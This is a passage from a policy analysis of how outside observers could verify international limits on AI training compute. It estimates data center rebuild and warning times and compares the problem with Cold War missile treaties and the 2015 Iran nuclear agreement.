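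Colossus 1 shows that an outsider may notice little of such a change. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Epoch AI raised its estimate from 200,000 to 276,000 H100-equivalents. Its evidence for the types of chips came from Musk's posts, but satellite images did show that xAI replaced all the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers between September 2025 and February 2026. During that work, Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000, then put it back to 276,000 in November, when a third substation was due to supply the building.

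Operators also replace chips routinely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a four-year cycle and cite an investment firm's range of three to six years. A state could therefore explain truckloads of new servers as ordinary maintenance. An agreement that let existing clusters keep running would need to record which chips were installed, because neither the size of the building nor its power supply would reveal the growth in computing power.

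### The routes compared

The table lists the five starting points, with new sites split by whether a building already exists. The durations for idle and stored chips are estimates. Those for new sites come from the records of xAI, OpenAI and Google and from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| Starting point | Duration | Slowest part | What is visible from outside, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle cluster, power still connected | Days to weeks (assumed) | Testing and repairs | Heat, vapour and turning fans, once it is running |
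| Stored chips, intact building | One to five months (estimated from installation elsewhere) | Racks and network | Deliveries and cars during the work; heat afterwards |
| Chips in hand, existing factory or warehouse | Four months for 100,000 H100-equivalents; eight for 278,000 | Power and cooling | Generators and chillers, from about three months to six weeks before the start |
| Chips in hand, new building | 13 to 28 months | Construction and power | Land clearing, more than a year before the start |
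| Newer chips in a running data center | Weeks to months (assumed) | Chip supply, sometimes new cooling | Often nothing; cooling work if the old plant is inadequate |
| No chips and no power | 18 to 30 months in the United States, plus a year to reach full capacity | Grid connection, transformers and turbines | Land clearing and electrical work, usually more than a year before the start |

Getting chips could also be the slowest part of building a cluster from nothing, but only for a state without its own supply. Under Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2026, Huawei makes enough chips in about six weeks for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state that had closed its chip factories under the agreement would first have to reopen them, and the construction records don't show how long that would take.

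The fastest routes are therefore the hardest to detect in advance. An observer can watch a new campus being built for more than a year before it opens, but a restart shows no outside sign until the chips are running. Estimates of rebuild time are uncertain mainly because observers don't know which route the state can take. That depends mostly on how many chips it has in storage, which satellites cannot count.

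### How accurate outside forecasts have been

Nobody appears to have published a study of how well outsiders estimate rebuild time. The closest substitute is to compare old forecasts for new sites with what happened. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when several American data centers would pass one gigawatt of total power, and two of those dates are easy to check.

It expected Colossus 2 to reach one gigawatt in February 2026, which matched xAI's own projection of 12 months for the build. According to its later log, the site had 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW in mid-June, so total power probably passed one gigawatt between those dates, two to four months late. One site is too few to estimate how large such errors usually are.

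For a monitor, this is the safer kind of error because it leads to an early alarm. The error may not be the same for a secret project. A state breaking an agreement would publish no schedule, so the monitor would have to work from images and typical construction times. If the state built faster than usual, the forecast date would be too late.

Outsiders can also be slow to confirm that a site is running. Epoch AI dates the opening of the second building in Omaha to 19 November 2024, but according to its log, its analysts were confident of this only on 21 April 2025, five months later. That delay is longer than the first Colossus build took, though the analysts had no reason to hurry and an intelligence agency would presumably look more often.

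### Warning time for a fast and a slow route

A state's rebuild time is useful to an observer only if some of it is left when the observer works out what is going on. Three delays reduce the warning time:

warning time = rebuild time − (delay before the first visible sign + wait for the next usable image + time for analysis)

The first delay depends on what counts as a sign. At Colossus 1, a new road appeared on the first day of Epoch AI's log, but a road beside an old factory could be for almost anything. The mobile generators that arrived in June were a more useful sign, because a vacant factory does not need them. If they arrived in mid-June, that was about 52 days into the project.

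The wait for an image depends on how sharp it has to be. Low-resolution satellites photograph a site about every three days, according to Epoch AI, although clouds can hide it. High-resolution images are sporadic. A government can order them for places it already suspects, but not for every factory in a country.

Analysis takes longest when nothing identifies the project. At the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates, 165 days passed between a satellite image of the construction yards and the company's announcement of what they were for. A secret project would have no announcement, so identifying it could take even longer unless the cooling equipment or an informant revealed its purpose.

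The table applies the formula to a fast route and a slow one. The warning times are calculated from recorded dates and stated assumptions, not taken from published estimates.

| | Existing factory, chips in hand | New building, no chips or power |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild time | 131 days (Colossus 1) | About 910 days (30 months, American site on the grid) |
| Delay before the first useful sign | 52 days | 180 days (assumed, for planning and buying equipment) |
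| Wait for a usable image | 14 days (assumed) | 3 days |
| Time for analysis | 14 days (assumed) | 165 days (as at Ajman) |
| Warning time | 51 days | About 560 days |

The slow route gives the other parties about a year and a half of warning, long enough to ask for an explanation, negotiate and prepare a response. Even if all three delays were twice as long, about seven months would remain. If the delays on the fast route were doubled, the observer would recognise the cluster 29 days after it had reached full size.

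Earlier recognition would also help on the fast route. If an informant had reported xAI's plans on the day the road appeared, 103 days would have remained instead of 51 after two weeks of waiting and two of analysis. This is a good reason to combine images with human sources and customs records, which can reveal a site's purpose before any equipment arrives.

An idle cluster shows no visible sign of restarting until its chips are already running, so the observer can never get advance warning. With the same two weeks for an image and two for analysis, the observer would learn of the restart 28 days after it happened. Daily thermal images and automatic alerts could shorten this delay to a few days but not eliminate it.

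### Training time and compute thresholds

A cluster breaks a limit on training computation only after running long enough to complete the forbidden amount, so high limits give the observer additional time. Koopmanschap and Barten list the strict limits in four proposals: 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by MIRI researchers, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in separate proposals by Miotti and Aguirre.

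The table gives the time needed to reach each limit, assuming that each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The last column applies the same assumptions to Colossus 1 as it grew, according to Epoch AI's log, and also assumes that xAI used every chip for a single training run from the first day. All the figures are calculations from these assumptions, not published results.

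| Limit | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | Colossus 1, counted from the first visible work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 7 hours | About 3 days | 110 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3 days | About 29 days | 121 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 290 days | About 8 years | About 360 days |

At the two lower limits, training time adds almost nothing to the warning time. Colossus 1 could have passed 10²⁵ FLOP before it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, by running only the first 25,000 for 12 days. The relevant rebuild time for such a limit is therefore how long it takes to get the first part of a cluster running, not to finish it. An observer who recognised the project on day 80, as in the fast example above, would have had 41 days before the cluster could have passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

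At 10²⁷ FLOP, the same observer would have had about nine months. A larger cluster would not have shortened the total time for construction and training by much. Colossus 2 started with 278,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times the starting capacity of Colossus 1, but took longer to build. It could have reached 10²⁷ FLOP about 11 months after land clearing began, compared with about 12 for Colossus 1.

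The limit matters even more for an idle cluster of 100,000 H100s. In the 28 days before the observer learned of the restart, the cluster could have completed almost ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about a tenth of a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The other parties would still have more than eight months to respond before the larger run finished. If an agreement leaves large clusters intact but switched off, outside observation is therefore much safer to rely on for a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP than for one near 10²⁵.

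A higher limit gives more time partly because it permits more computation, and a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP may be too high to prevent what the parties are worried about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for dangerous abilities, so an agreement would have to lower its limit over time. Each tenfold reduction cuts the time a cluster of a given size needs to reach the limit by a factor of ten, but doesn't change the time needed to build the cluster.

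The long training time at 10²⁷ FLOP also gives warning only if the observer finds the cluster. A single site with 10,000 H100s is a minor concern because it would need about eight years. Ten such sites could finish in about 290 days if the developer could train one model across all of them without losing much speed. Each would draw about 10 MW, the size at which satellite searches start to become unreliable, so the observer might miss them.

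## Strategic arms treaties: what was verified from outside, and where the comparison holds

Missile treaties faced a storage problem that limits on AI chips would also face. Satellites could photograph missile launch sites but not spare missiles in a warehouse, so in the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union limited mainly what the other side could see from outside. When later agreements covered things that were smaller or easier to store, the parties added inspectors.

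### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union held the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from 1969 to 1972. Neither would accept foreign inspectors, so officials intensively researched ways to check an agreement without entering the other country, according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. They chose "national technical means", which The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites.

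The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, one of which froze offensive forces. According to the text in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have at most 710 launchers on submarines, and the Soviet Union 950.

A fixed launcher is usually a silo, a concrete-lined shaft. Building one takes a lot of digging in the open, and the finished silo can't move. Missiles can be stored in any large shed, so the agreement put no limit on them. That was acceptable because a missile without a launcher is of little use in a sudden war. A freeze on new silos was also easier to check than a cap on their total number, since any new silo was a breach even if analysts disagreed about how many already existed.

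The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Both governments feared that a nationwide defence on one side would push the other into building more missiles to overcome it. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, let each side defend two small areas, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. Each area could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles "at launch sites". This limit did not cover interceptors stored elsewhere, which satellites could not count. To make those less useful, the treaty also banned equipment for reloading launchers quickly.

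Both agreements committed each side not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately conceal things from them, but neither side had to change its current building or assembly practices. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so, and the American delegation was worried enough about this to make a formal statement. The same exception in an AI agreement would permit the indoor substations and chillers that already make some data centers hard to recognise.

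The Interim Agreement also left out mobile missiles. The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers, which satellites would struggle to count, but withdrew the proposal to get an agreement. It announced that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but the Soviet Union had not promised to refrain from deploying them.

### Counting rules and observable differences in SALT II

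A bigger problem was that the 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides were soon fitting their missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and a silo whose missile carried ten warheads looked much the same as one whose missile carried a single warhead.

SALT II, signed in June 1979, dealt with this through counting rules (text in The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. Each missile could carry no more warheads than the most seen on its type in a flight test by 1 May 1979, which was four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18.

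Some of these missiles also came in a single-warhead version. The United States argued that nobody could tell the versions apart once a missile was in its silo, so each had to be counted as carrying the maximum number of warheads (Congressional Research Service, 1982). This made the count less accurate, but both sides could agree on it.

Other rules made weapons easier to distinguish. An aircraft that looked like a heavy bomber counted as one unless visible differences showed that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and it agreed to modify them within six months so that satellite images would show they were tankers. Most new weapons began to count when they left the final assembly building, and submarine launchers when the submarine began sea trials, because that was when a satellite might first see them.

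SALT II also covered spare missiles, though only near silos. Neither side could store more than one missile per launcher at a launch site, develop equipment for rapid reloading, or cover silos with shelters that impeded satellite observation. The main limits did not cap the total number of missiles in warehouses elsewhere.

Test data were harder to regulate. During a flight test, a missile sends measurements to its engineers by radio, and foreign listening stations can record them. The treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, so the two sides could disagree about almost any test. The data mattered because a missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload capacity differed by more than 5 percent from those of an existing type. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that Soviet encryption could prevent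 the United States from distinguishing between a forbidden new missile and a permitted modification.

The US Senate never approved SALT II, although both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. Its methods survived in later treaties.

### Inspections and open display in the INF Treaty and START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both sides to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Counting launchers from space was no longer enough, because the ban covered every missile, including those in storage, and many of the missiles were on mobile launchers. The treaty text in the Los Angeles Times (1987) includes a protocol on inspections.

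The parties needed inspectors partly to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two had the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, and inspectors told them apart with detectors that measured neutrons from the warheads. The treaty also placed permanent monitors outside one missile factory in each country. The German Federal Foreign Office describes this as treating a plant as a "black box", because the monitors check what enters and leaves without having to see the work inside.

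The INF Treaty added a cooperative measure for satellites. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at an SS-25 base and drive the launchers into the open. The Soviet Union had to begin the display within six hours of the request and continue it until twelve hours after the request.

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, combined all of these methods. It banned most encryption of test data and required the two sides to exchange recordings. It allowed several types of inspection, including some to count the warheads on a missile. Each side could ask the other to display mobile launchers or bombers. A side that scrapped a bomber had to cut it apart and leave the pieces in the open for 90 days.

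START also limited spare missiles for mobile launchers, because a hidden stock of them would have been the most useful to a cheater. Monitors at the factory gates could count new missiles leaving. This counting is the closest precedent in missile treaties for chip accounting, and it depended on access to the factories.

Counting rules sometimes produced odd results. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department document, notes that empty silos still counted as deployed launchers after the United States retired its Peacekeeper missiles. The rules also kept counting 96 launch tubes on four submarines that could no longer fire ballistic missiles. A similar rule for AI might count every data hall as if it were full of the best available chips. A state with older chips or half-empty halls would object, but an outside observer could apply the rule without knowing what was inside.

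Applying the rule to the campus in Ulanqab could more than double Epoch AI's estimate of its computing capacity. The state could get a lower figure only by dismantling the building's power supply or letting in inspectors.

### The expiry of New START, and verification without inspectors

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, ending its binding limits, data exchanges, inspection rights and ban on interfering with the other side's satellites. Both countries can still photograph each other's silos by satellite, but neither is required to help the other monitor its forces.

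Before the expiry, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposed a temporary arrangement that would rely on satellites and "cooperative technical means". The two countries would keep New START's limits, resume their notifications and data exchanges, and continue to leave each other's satellites alone. They would also make their weapons easier to count from space:

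| Object | What the owner would do | What the observer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Open the door as a satellite passes | Whether there is a missile inside |
| Mobile launcher or bomber | Mark it with a unique code | How many there are, without counting any twice |
| Missile warheads | Uncover the top of the missile | The largest number it could be carrying |
| Weapons store | Nothing; radar satellites watch for traffic | Whether anyone may be moving weapons in or out |

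A satellite couldn't tell a real warhead from a decoy, so the third measure would give only an upper limit. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellites would leave some uncertainty, but argues that such an arrangement would be easier to negotiate than inspections and would make cheating more expensive.

For AI clusters, most of these displays would be less informative. Opening a data hall's roof might show whether the racks were there, but not which chips they held or how many more were in storage. A state that had shut down a cluster could provide better evidence by removing the transformers and chillers and leaving them beside the building, like the pieces of a scrapped bomber. This would show that the site could not restart within days, though the state could still use its chips elsewhere.

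### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Missile defence needs interceptors and radars to guide them. The interceptors are fairly small and quick to deploy, while a large radar takes years to build. The ABM Treaty therefore put strict limits on large radars, including those meant only to give early warning of an attack. New early-warning radars had to be near a country's border and face outward, so they would be little use for guiding interceptors across its interior. Satellite images could show both where a radar was and which way it faced.

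In July 1983 American analysts discovered a large radar near Abalakovo, in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia. It was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was 95 metres long and would be about 86 metres high when finished.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) explains how analysts estimated when construction of the radar began. They had no pictures of the start of the work, so they compared the site with similar radars they had followed for longer. One building was at roughly the same stage as its counterpart at Sary-Shagan had been two years after ground was first disturbed there, and as its counterpart at Pechora had been after two and a half years. They concluded that the Soviet Union had been building at Abalakovo for two to two and a half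 years and could finish the exterior by 1986.

The Los Angeles Times blamed cloud and the long northern nights for the delay in finding something so large, and one of the two buildings was under cloud in the first image. Analysts may also have had little reason to look at that forest, since the treaty forbade such a radar there. The case supports the doubt about searches for undeclared clusters, because it shows that a building can escape notice for years even when it is easy to recognise in a photograph.

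The United States nevertheless had about four years' warning, if the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* was right that the radar would start operating in 1987, about six years after construction began. The article counted the early discovery as a success for the treaty, because the cheating had become apparent long before it mattered militarily.

The images were less useful for showing the radar's purpose. Soviet officials said that it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The National Photographic Interpretation Center judged that it was for early warning, because its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of earlier Soviet warning radars. The radars that managed missile defence around Moscow leaned at 25 degrees. About twenty US senators argued in 1988 that the radar's position suggested it was for missile defence, because it was near missile bases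 and gave at least six minutes less warning than it could have elsewhere. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported a similar dispute within the administration.

The radar breached the treaty under either American explanation. Critics of the administration's arms control policy agreed, and so, privately, did at least one Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev. He wrote in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced the country's interior. Because the treaty restricted the radar's location and direction, the builder's intentions mattered much less. A limit on AI cluster size has the same advantage over a limit on what the chips are doing.

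The warning did not lead to a quick remedy. In July 1988 Colin Powell told President Reagan, in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, that his advisers disagreed about whether to declare a material breach, which would have allowed the United States to suspend parts of the treaty. They all regarded the ban on such radars as essential because the years needed to build one gave warning. Most thought the completed work had already used up some of that time.

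Later that year Frank Carlucci, in *Report to the President on Responses to Soviet ABM Treaty Violations*, reviewed possible military responses and found drawbacks in all of them. Few offered any immediate leverage, and Congress was unlikely to pay for them. The United States was already using the strongest response, which was to refuse to conclude new strategic arms treaties until the Soviet Union took the radar down.

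The Soviet Union had stopped construction in October 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, it then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union later dismantled the site. The admission came more than six years after the discovery, whereas the fast route to an AI cluster in the previous section left 51 days.

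Carlucci's report also warned that the time to respond could shrink once the radars were ready. The Soviet Union could deploy the first sites of one defence system within about two months of breaking ground. It also had eight other new large radars that were legal. American agencies agreed that these could technically provide tracking data for a wider defence, but disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would use them that way. Permitted data centers create a similar problem for an AI agreement, because their buildings, power and staff would let a state exceed the limit sooner.

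### Breakout time in the 2015 Iran agreement

In negotiating the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six major powers, American negotiators had an explicit target for breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They wanted it to be at least a year, up from an estimated two to three months. Breakout time did not include building the bomb itself, which would take longer and might be harder to observe.

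Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, reactor fuel typically 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), so the basic calculation is:

breakout time = SWU needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

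The US government did not publish its full calculation, but it can be roughly reconstructed from the agreement's limits. Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type and keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. The table assumes that each centrifuge produces 0.9 SWU per year and that one bomb requires 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the quantity international inspectors use for planning.

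| Situation | SWU needed | SWU per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement: about 9,000 centrifuges running and ample low-enriched uranium | 1,460 | 8,100 | About 2 months |
| At the agreement's limits | 4,420 | 4,550 | Just under 12 months |
| Same centrifuges, no enriched stock | 5,360 | 4,550 | About 14 months |
| At the limits, with another 5,060 stored centrifuges running after two months | 4,420 | 4,550, then 9,100 | About 7 months |

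The stock of low-enriched uranium matters so much because most of the enrichment work is in the early stages. Starting with enough reactor-grade material cuts the work for one bomb by almost three-quarters. Iran therefore had to give up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and also remove centrifuges.

The formula has the same structure as the one for training computation. The closest equivalent of low-enriched uranium would be a partly trained model that the state could keep training, though this would usually be a smaller head start. A state that had legally trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would still have 90 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run to do. The risk from stored machines is more similar in the two cases. Iran had roughly 13,000 surplus centrifuges, and returning fewer than half of them to service could have cut breakout time to about seven months.

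Almost every number in the calculation depended on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They measured the uranium stock, checked enrichment levels, counted the centrifuges and kept the surplus ones under seal. They were also to monitor the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium concentrate for 25. A satellite could photograph the entrances to the underground enrichment halls at Natanz and Fordow, but not the machines inside.

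Secret enrichment plants were an even bigger concern. The German Federal Foreign Office cites a study of wide-area environmental sampling, which tests air, water and soil for traces of nuclear work. The study found that gas-centrifuge plants would be the hardest facilities to detect, while plutonium separation from spent fuel would be easier to detect than most other activities. A small AI cluster is more like a centrifuge plant than a silo, because it too can fit inside an ordinary-looking building. But computing leaves no chemical trace of its own, while a centrifuge plant might leak traces of uranium.

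The agreement gave Iran and the other parties up to 24 days to settle a dispute over inspectors' access to a suspected undeclared site. That was about 7 percent of a one-year breakout time, but it would be nearly half of the 51 days of warning on the fast route to an AI cluster.

The estimate became much weaker when access ended. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Iran restricted inspections in 2021 and removed IAEA cameras in 2022. The agency then reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production. Inspectors could no longer say how many machines might be in storage. An observer outside a country with undeclared AI chips would be in this position from the start.

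### Missile treaties, the Iran agreement and AI clusters compared

The durations and sizes in the last column come from the earlier sections.

| Point | Missile treaties | Iran agreement | AI training clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Launchers and bombers; later also warheads | Centrifuges and kilograms of enriched uranium | Chips or computing capacity; an outside observer sees only buildings and power equipment |
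| Visibility from outside | Good for silos, bombers and submarines in port; poor for mobile missiles | Poor, except for the buildings | Good for large known sites; poor for sites below about 10 MW |
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Almost none for silos; some for rockets and radars | Fuel for power reactors | Very common |
| Stored stock | Not limited in SALT I; limited near silos in SALT II | Under seal, with inspectors checking | Unknown, perhaps by a million H100-equivalents or more |
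| Rebuild time | About six years for a large radar; two months for the first interceptor sites | About a year, by design | Days to more than two years |
| How much cheating matters | A few extra launchers among 2,250 change little | Material for one bomb could be decisive | At a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, one hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could be enough |
| How fast the limit goes out of date | Slowly for launchers, faster for warheads per launcher | Over about a decade, as centrifuges improve | Within a few years, as chips and algorithms improve |

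On most of these points, AI clusters are closer to Iran's centrifuges than to Soviet silos. This makes outside observation less promising, since the Iran agreement relied on inspectors far more than SALT did. The row on cheating is probably the most important. In 1985, after the Reagan administration had alleged fourteen Soviet violations, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Kenneth Adelman, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two superpowers with thousands of warheads each could tolerate some undetected cheating, but a strict AI agreement might fail because of a single site.

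Silos and data centers are both large, fixed and slow to build, so a freeze on new construction is the easiest limit to check for either. The comparison fails for their contents, because the one missile in a silo had to be flight-tested, and the other side could learn its maximum number of warheads from those tests. A data hall can hold any number of chips, and the operator can install faster ones without a test that outsiders would see. The capacity of a silo or a building can grow by a similar factor. An SS-18 could carry ten warheads where an older missile carried one, and the fifth building planned at Google's Omaha site would hold ten times as much computing capacity as the first. A counting rule based on the best chips on the market could partly make up for the lack of flight tests, but it would not cover a chip that a state had developed in secret.

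A data center is also easier to replace than a silo. An intercontinental missile needs a purpose-built launcher, while xAI built its first Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory.

Satellites cannot see stored missiles or stored chips. The treaties of the 1970s dealt with stored missiles by making them slow to use. An AI agreement could copy SALT II by banning storing chips near shut data centers, but the ban would be less effective because chips are easier to move. Intercontinental missiles are many metres long and need special vehicles and cranes, while a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. The servers for 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or roughly 80 ordinary truckloads, and could travel a long way in a day without looking unusual.

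Large radars and power connections are among the slowest parts of a larger system to build, so limiting them should give warning of a breakout. But a large radar has few other uses and an unmistakable shape, while steelworks and chip factories also need large substations. The treaty could specify where a radar stood and which way it faced, but no equivalent rule would distinguish a substation that serves an AI cluster from one that serves a smelter.

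Grid power is also easier to replace. xAI used mobile generators at Memphis while it waited for a grid connection. The Soviet Union had smaller radars that it could set up faster, and Carlucci's report said that deploying some of them at Gomel clearly violated the ABM Treaty. The treaty banned mobile land-based radars for missile defence, but an AI agreement could hardly ban mobile generators. Power connections would still be worth monitoring at sites the observer already knows, where a new substation or row of turbines has fewer innocent explanations.

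### Whether nuclear verification is a precedent for AI

In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker reviews how verification worked under several kinds of nuclear treaty and concludes that states could reduce the known problems of verifying an AI agreement to a level that nuclear treaties handled successfully. His conclusion applies mainly to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. It also depends on preparation, including ways to check chips without exposing secrets and a partial verification system that states could extend quickly once they wanted an agreement.

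Help Net Security takes the opposite view in an article about military AI. It argues that nuclear treaties were enforceable because an outsider could measure something physical, such as neutrons from a warhead, and that AI has no comparable signal. An outsider cannot tell from a model's code and parameters whether it would escalate a conflict or disobey an order. Software also leaves nothing to weigh or count, and a civilian model can look the same as a military one.

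The two arguments concern different promises, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Help Net Security article is convincing about promises that a model will behave in a certain way. A promise to limit computing capacity involves things that can be measured, and the same article acknowledges that computing leaves a footprint and suggests monitoring it.

Baker's optimism doesn't apply to observation from outside, because the methods he wants states to develop would check hardware that inspectors can reach. The history of the treaties supports this distinction. National technical means were enough for silos, and they exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar. For warheads on a missile, missiles in storage and centrifuges, the parties either accepted a crude counting rule or let inspectors in.

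Baker's advice to build part of the system early is useful even without inspectors. Analysts could date the Krasnoyarsk radar within months of finding it because they already had years of images of Pechora and Sary-Shagan. Epoch AI's construction logs could help analysts date data centers in the same way, but most of the logged sites are American, and a Chinese cluster may not follow the same stages.

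## Studies of whole agreements: how far outside observation can be relied on

Several research groups have designed whole agreements on AI, or the checks for them, and their designs rely on outside observation for only a small part of verification. They use satellites and intelligence mainly to look for undeclared facilities, and leave most other checks to inspectors, monitoring devices and chip tracking. The designs rest on argument and expert judgement, because no state has yet tried such an agreement, so they are weaker evidence than measurements of real data centers. They still indicate what satellites would have to do once the rest of the system was in place, which is useful to anyone who wants to build part of it early.

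### What four designs ask of outside observers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, has the strictest limits. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than some openly available models of 2025 needed (DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips.

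The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single permitted cluster is unlikely to reach the upper limit. But it would pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so the rule on cluster size does not stop a developer from training without approval between the two thresholds.

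Intelligence agencies and domestic police would look for existing chips by combining supply chain records, mandatory reports, open sources, power monitoring and whistleblowers. They could also use challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The draft explicitly supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so national technical means would have a recognised place in it. But satellites could do little to find clusters of 17 chips. They would be most useful at the beginning, to check that each state had declared its large sites.

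The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would let developers get more from the same computation. States would check this through interviews and whistleblowers, since such research needs no unusual building. The MIRI researchers believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

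*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how states could check compliance with any rule on large-scale computing, which it defines as using thousands of AI chips for several months. It does not propose a limit of its own. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states developed it fully.

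National intelligence has many precedents, and a state may be able to use it without anyone's permission. However, Baker and colleagues consider its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties would find it hard to check. This could matter if a state needed to persuade other governments to respond to a violation. Commercial satellite images are easier for other governments to check because any of them can buy the images, but the six-layer design uses them only as a supplement.

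Their judgements draw on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and appeared in a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be available soonest. The chip features and monitoring devices still need a lot of research before they could withstand a determined cheater, so an agreement in the near future would rely more on people and intelligence than the full six-layer design would.

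The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, also does not specify the limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who list the methods in this report and seven other proposals, it includes satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, whistleblowers and human intelligence for finding hidden sites. It also includes inspectors, cameras and technical devices at known sites, and inspections of chip factories to track new chips.

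*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, companies make all their AI research public and increase their models' abilities slowly. The AI Futures Project does not predict that governments will adopt the plan, but it does try to predict what would happen if they did.

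Plan A would let many chips run finished models while preventing them from training new ones. Operators would remove the fast network between racks. They would also have to slow the remaining network, which developers might otherwise use for training. Verifiers would recompute samples of the chips' output to check that they came from an approved model. None of this would be visible from outside, so satellites would again be useful mainly for finding secret projects.

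| Design | Limit | Satellites and intelligence | Inspectors, devices and chip tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Help find existing chips; support independent American and Chinese checks | Watch chips in monitored sites; track new chips |
| Six-layer design | None specified; covers thousands of chips used for months | Intelligence is one of six layers; satellites are a supplement | Check what declared chips are doing |
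| Oxford report | None specified | Help find hidden sites | Check known sites and chip production |
| Plan A | Slow, public progress; many chips barred from training | Help find covert projects | Check that chips only run approved models |

### The hidden share of computing power in Plan A

Plan A accepts that some computing power may escape monitoring. It assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them for AI research and development. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the total. At the optimistic end of its 80 percent confidence interval, Plan A estimates that states might keep the unmonitored share as low as 0.1 percent, or 200,000 H100-equivalents.

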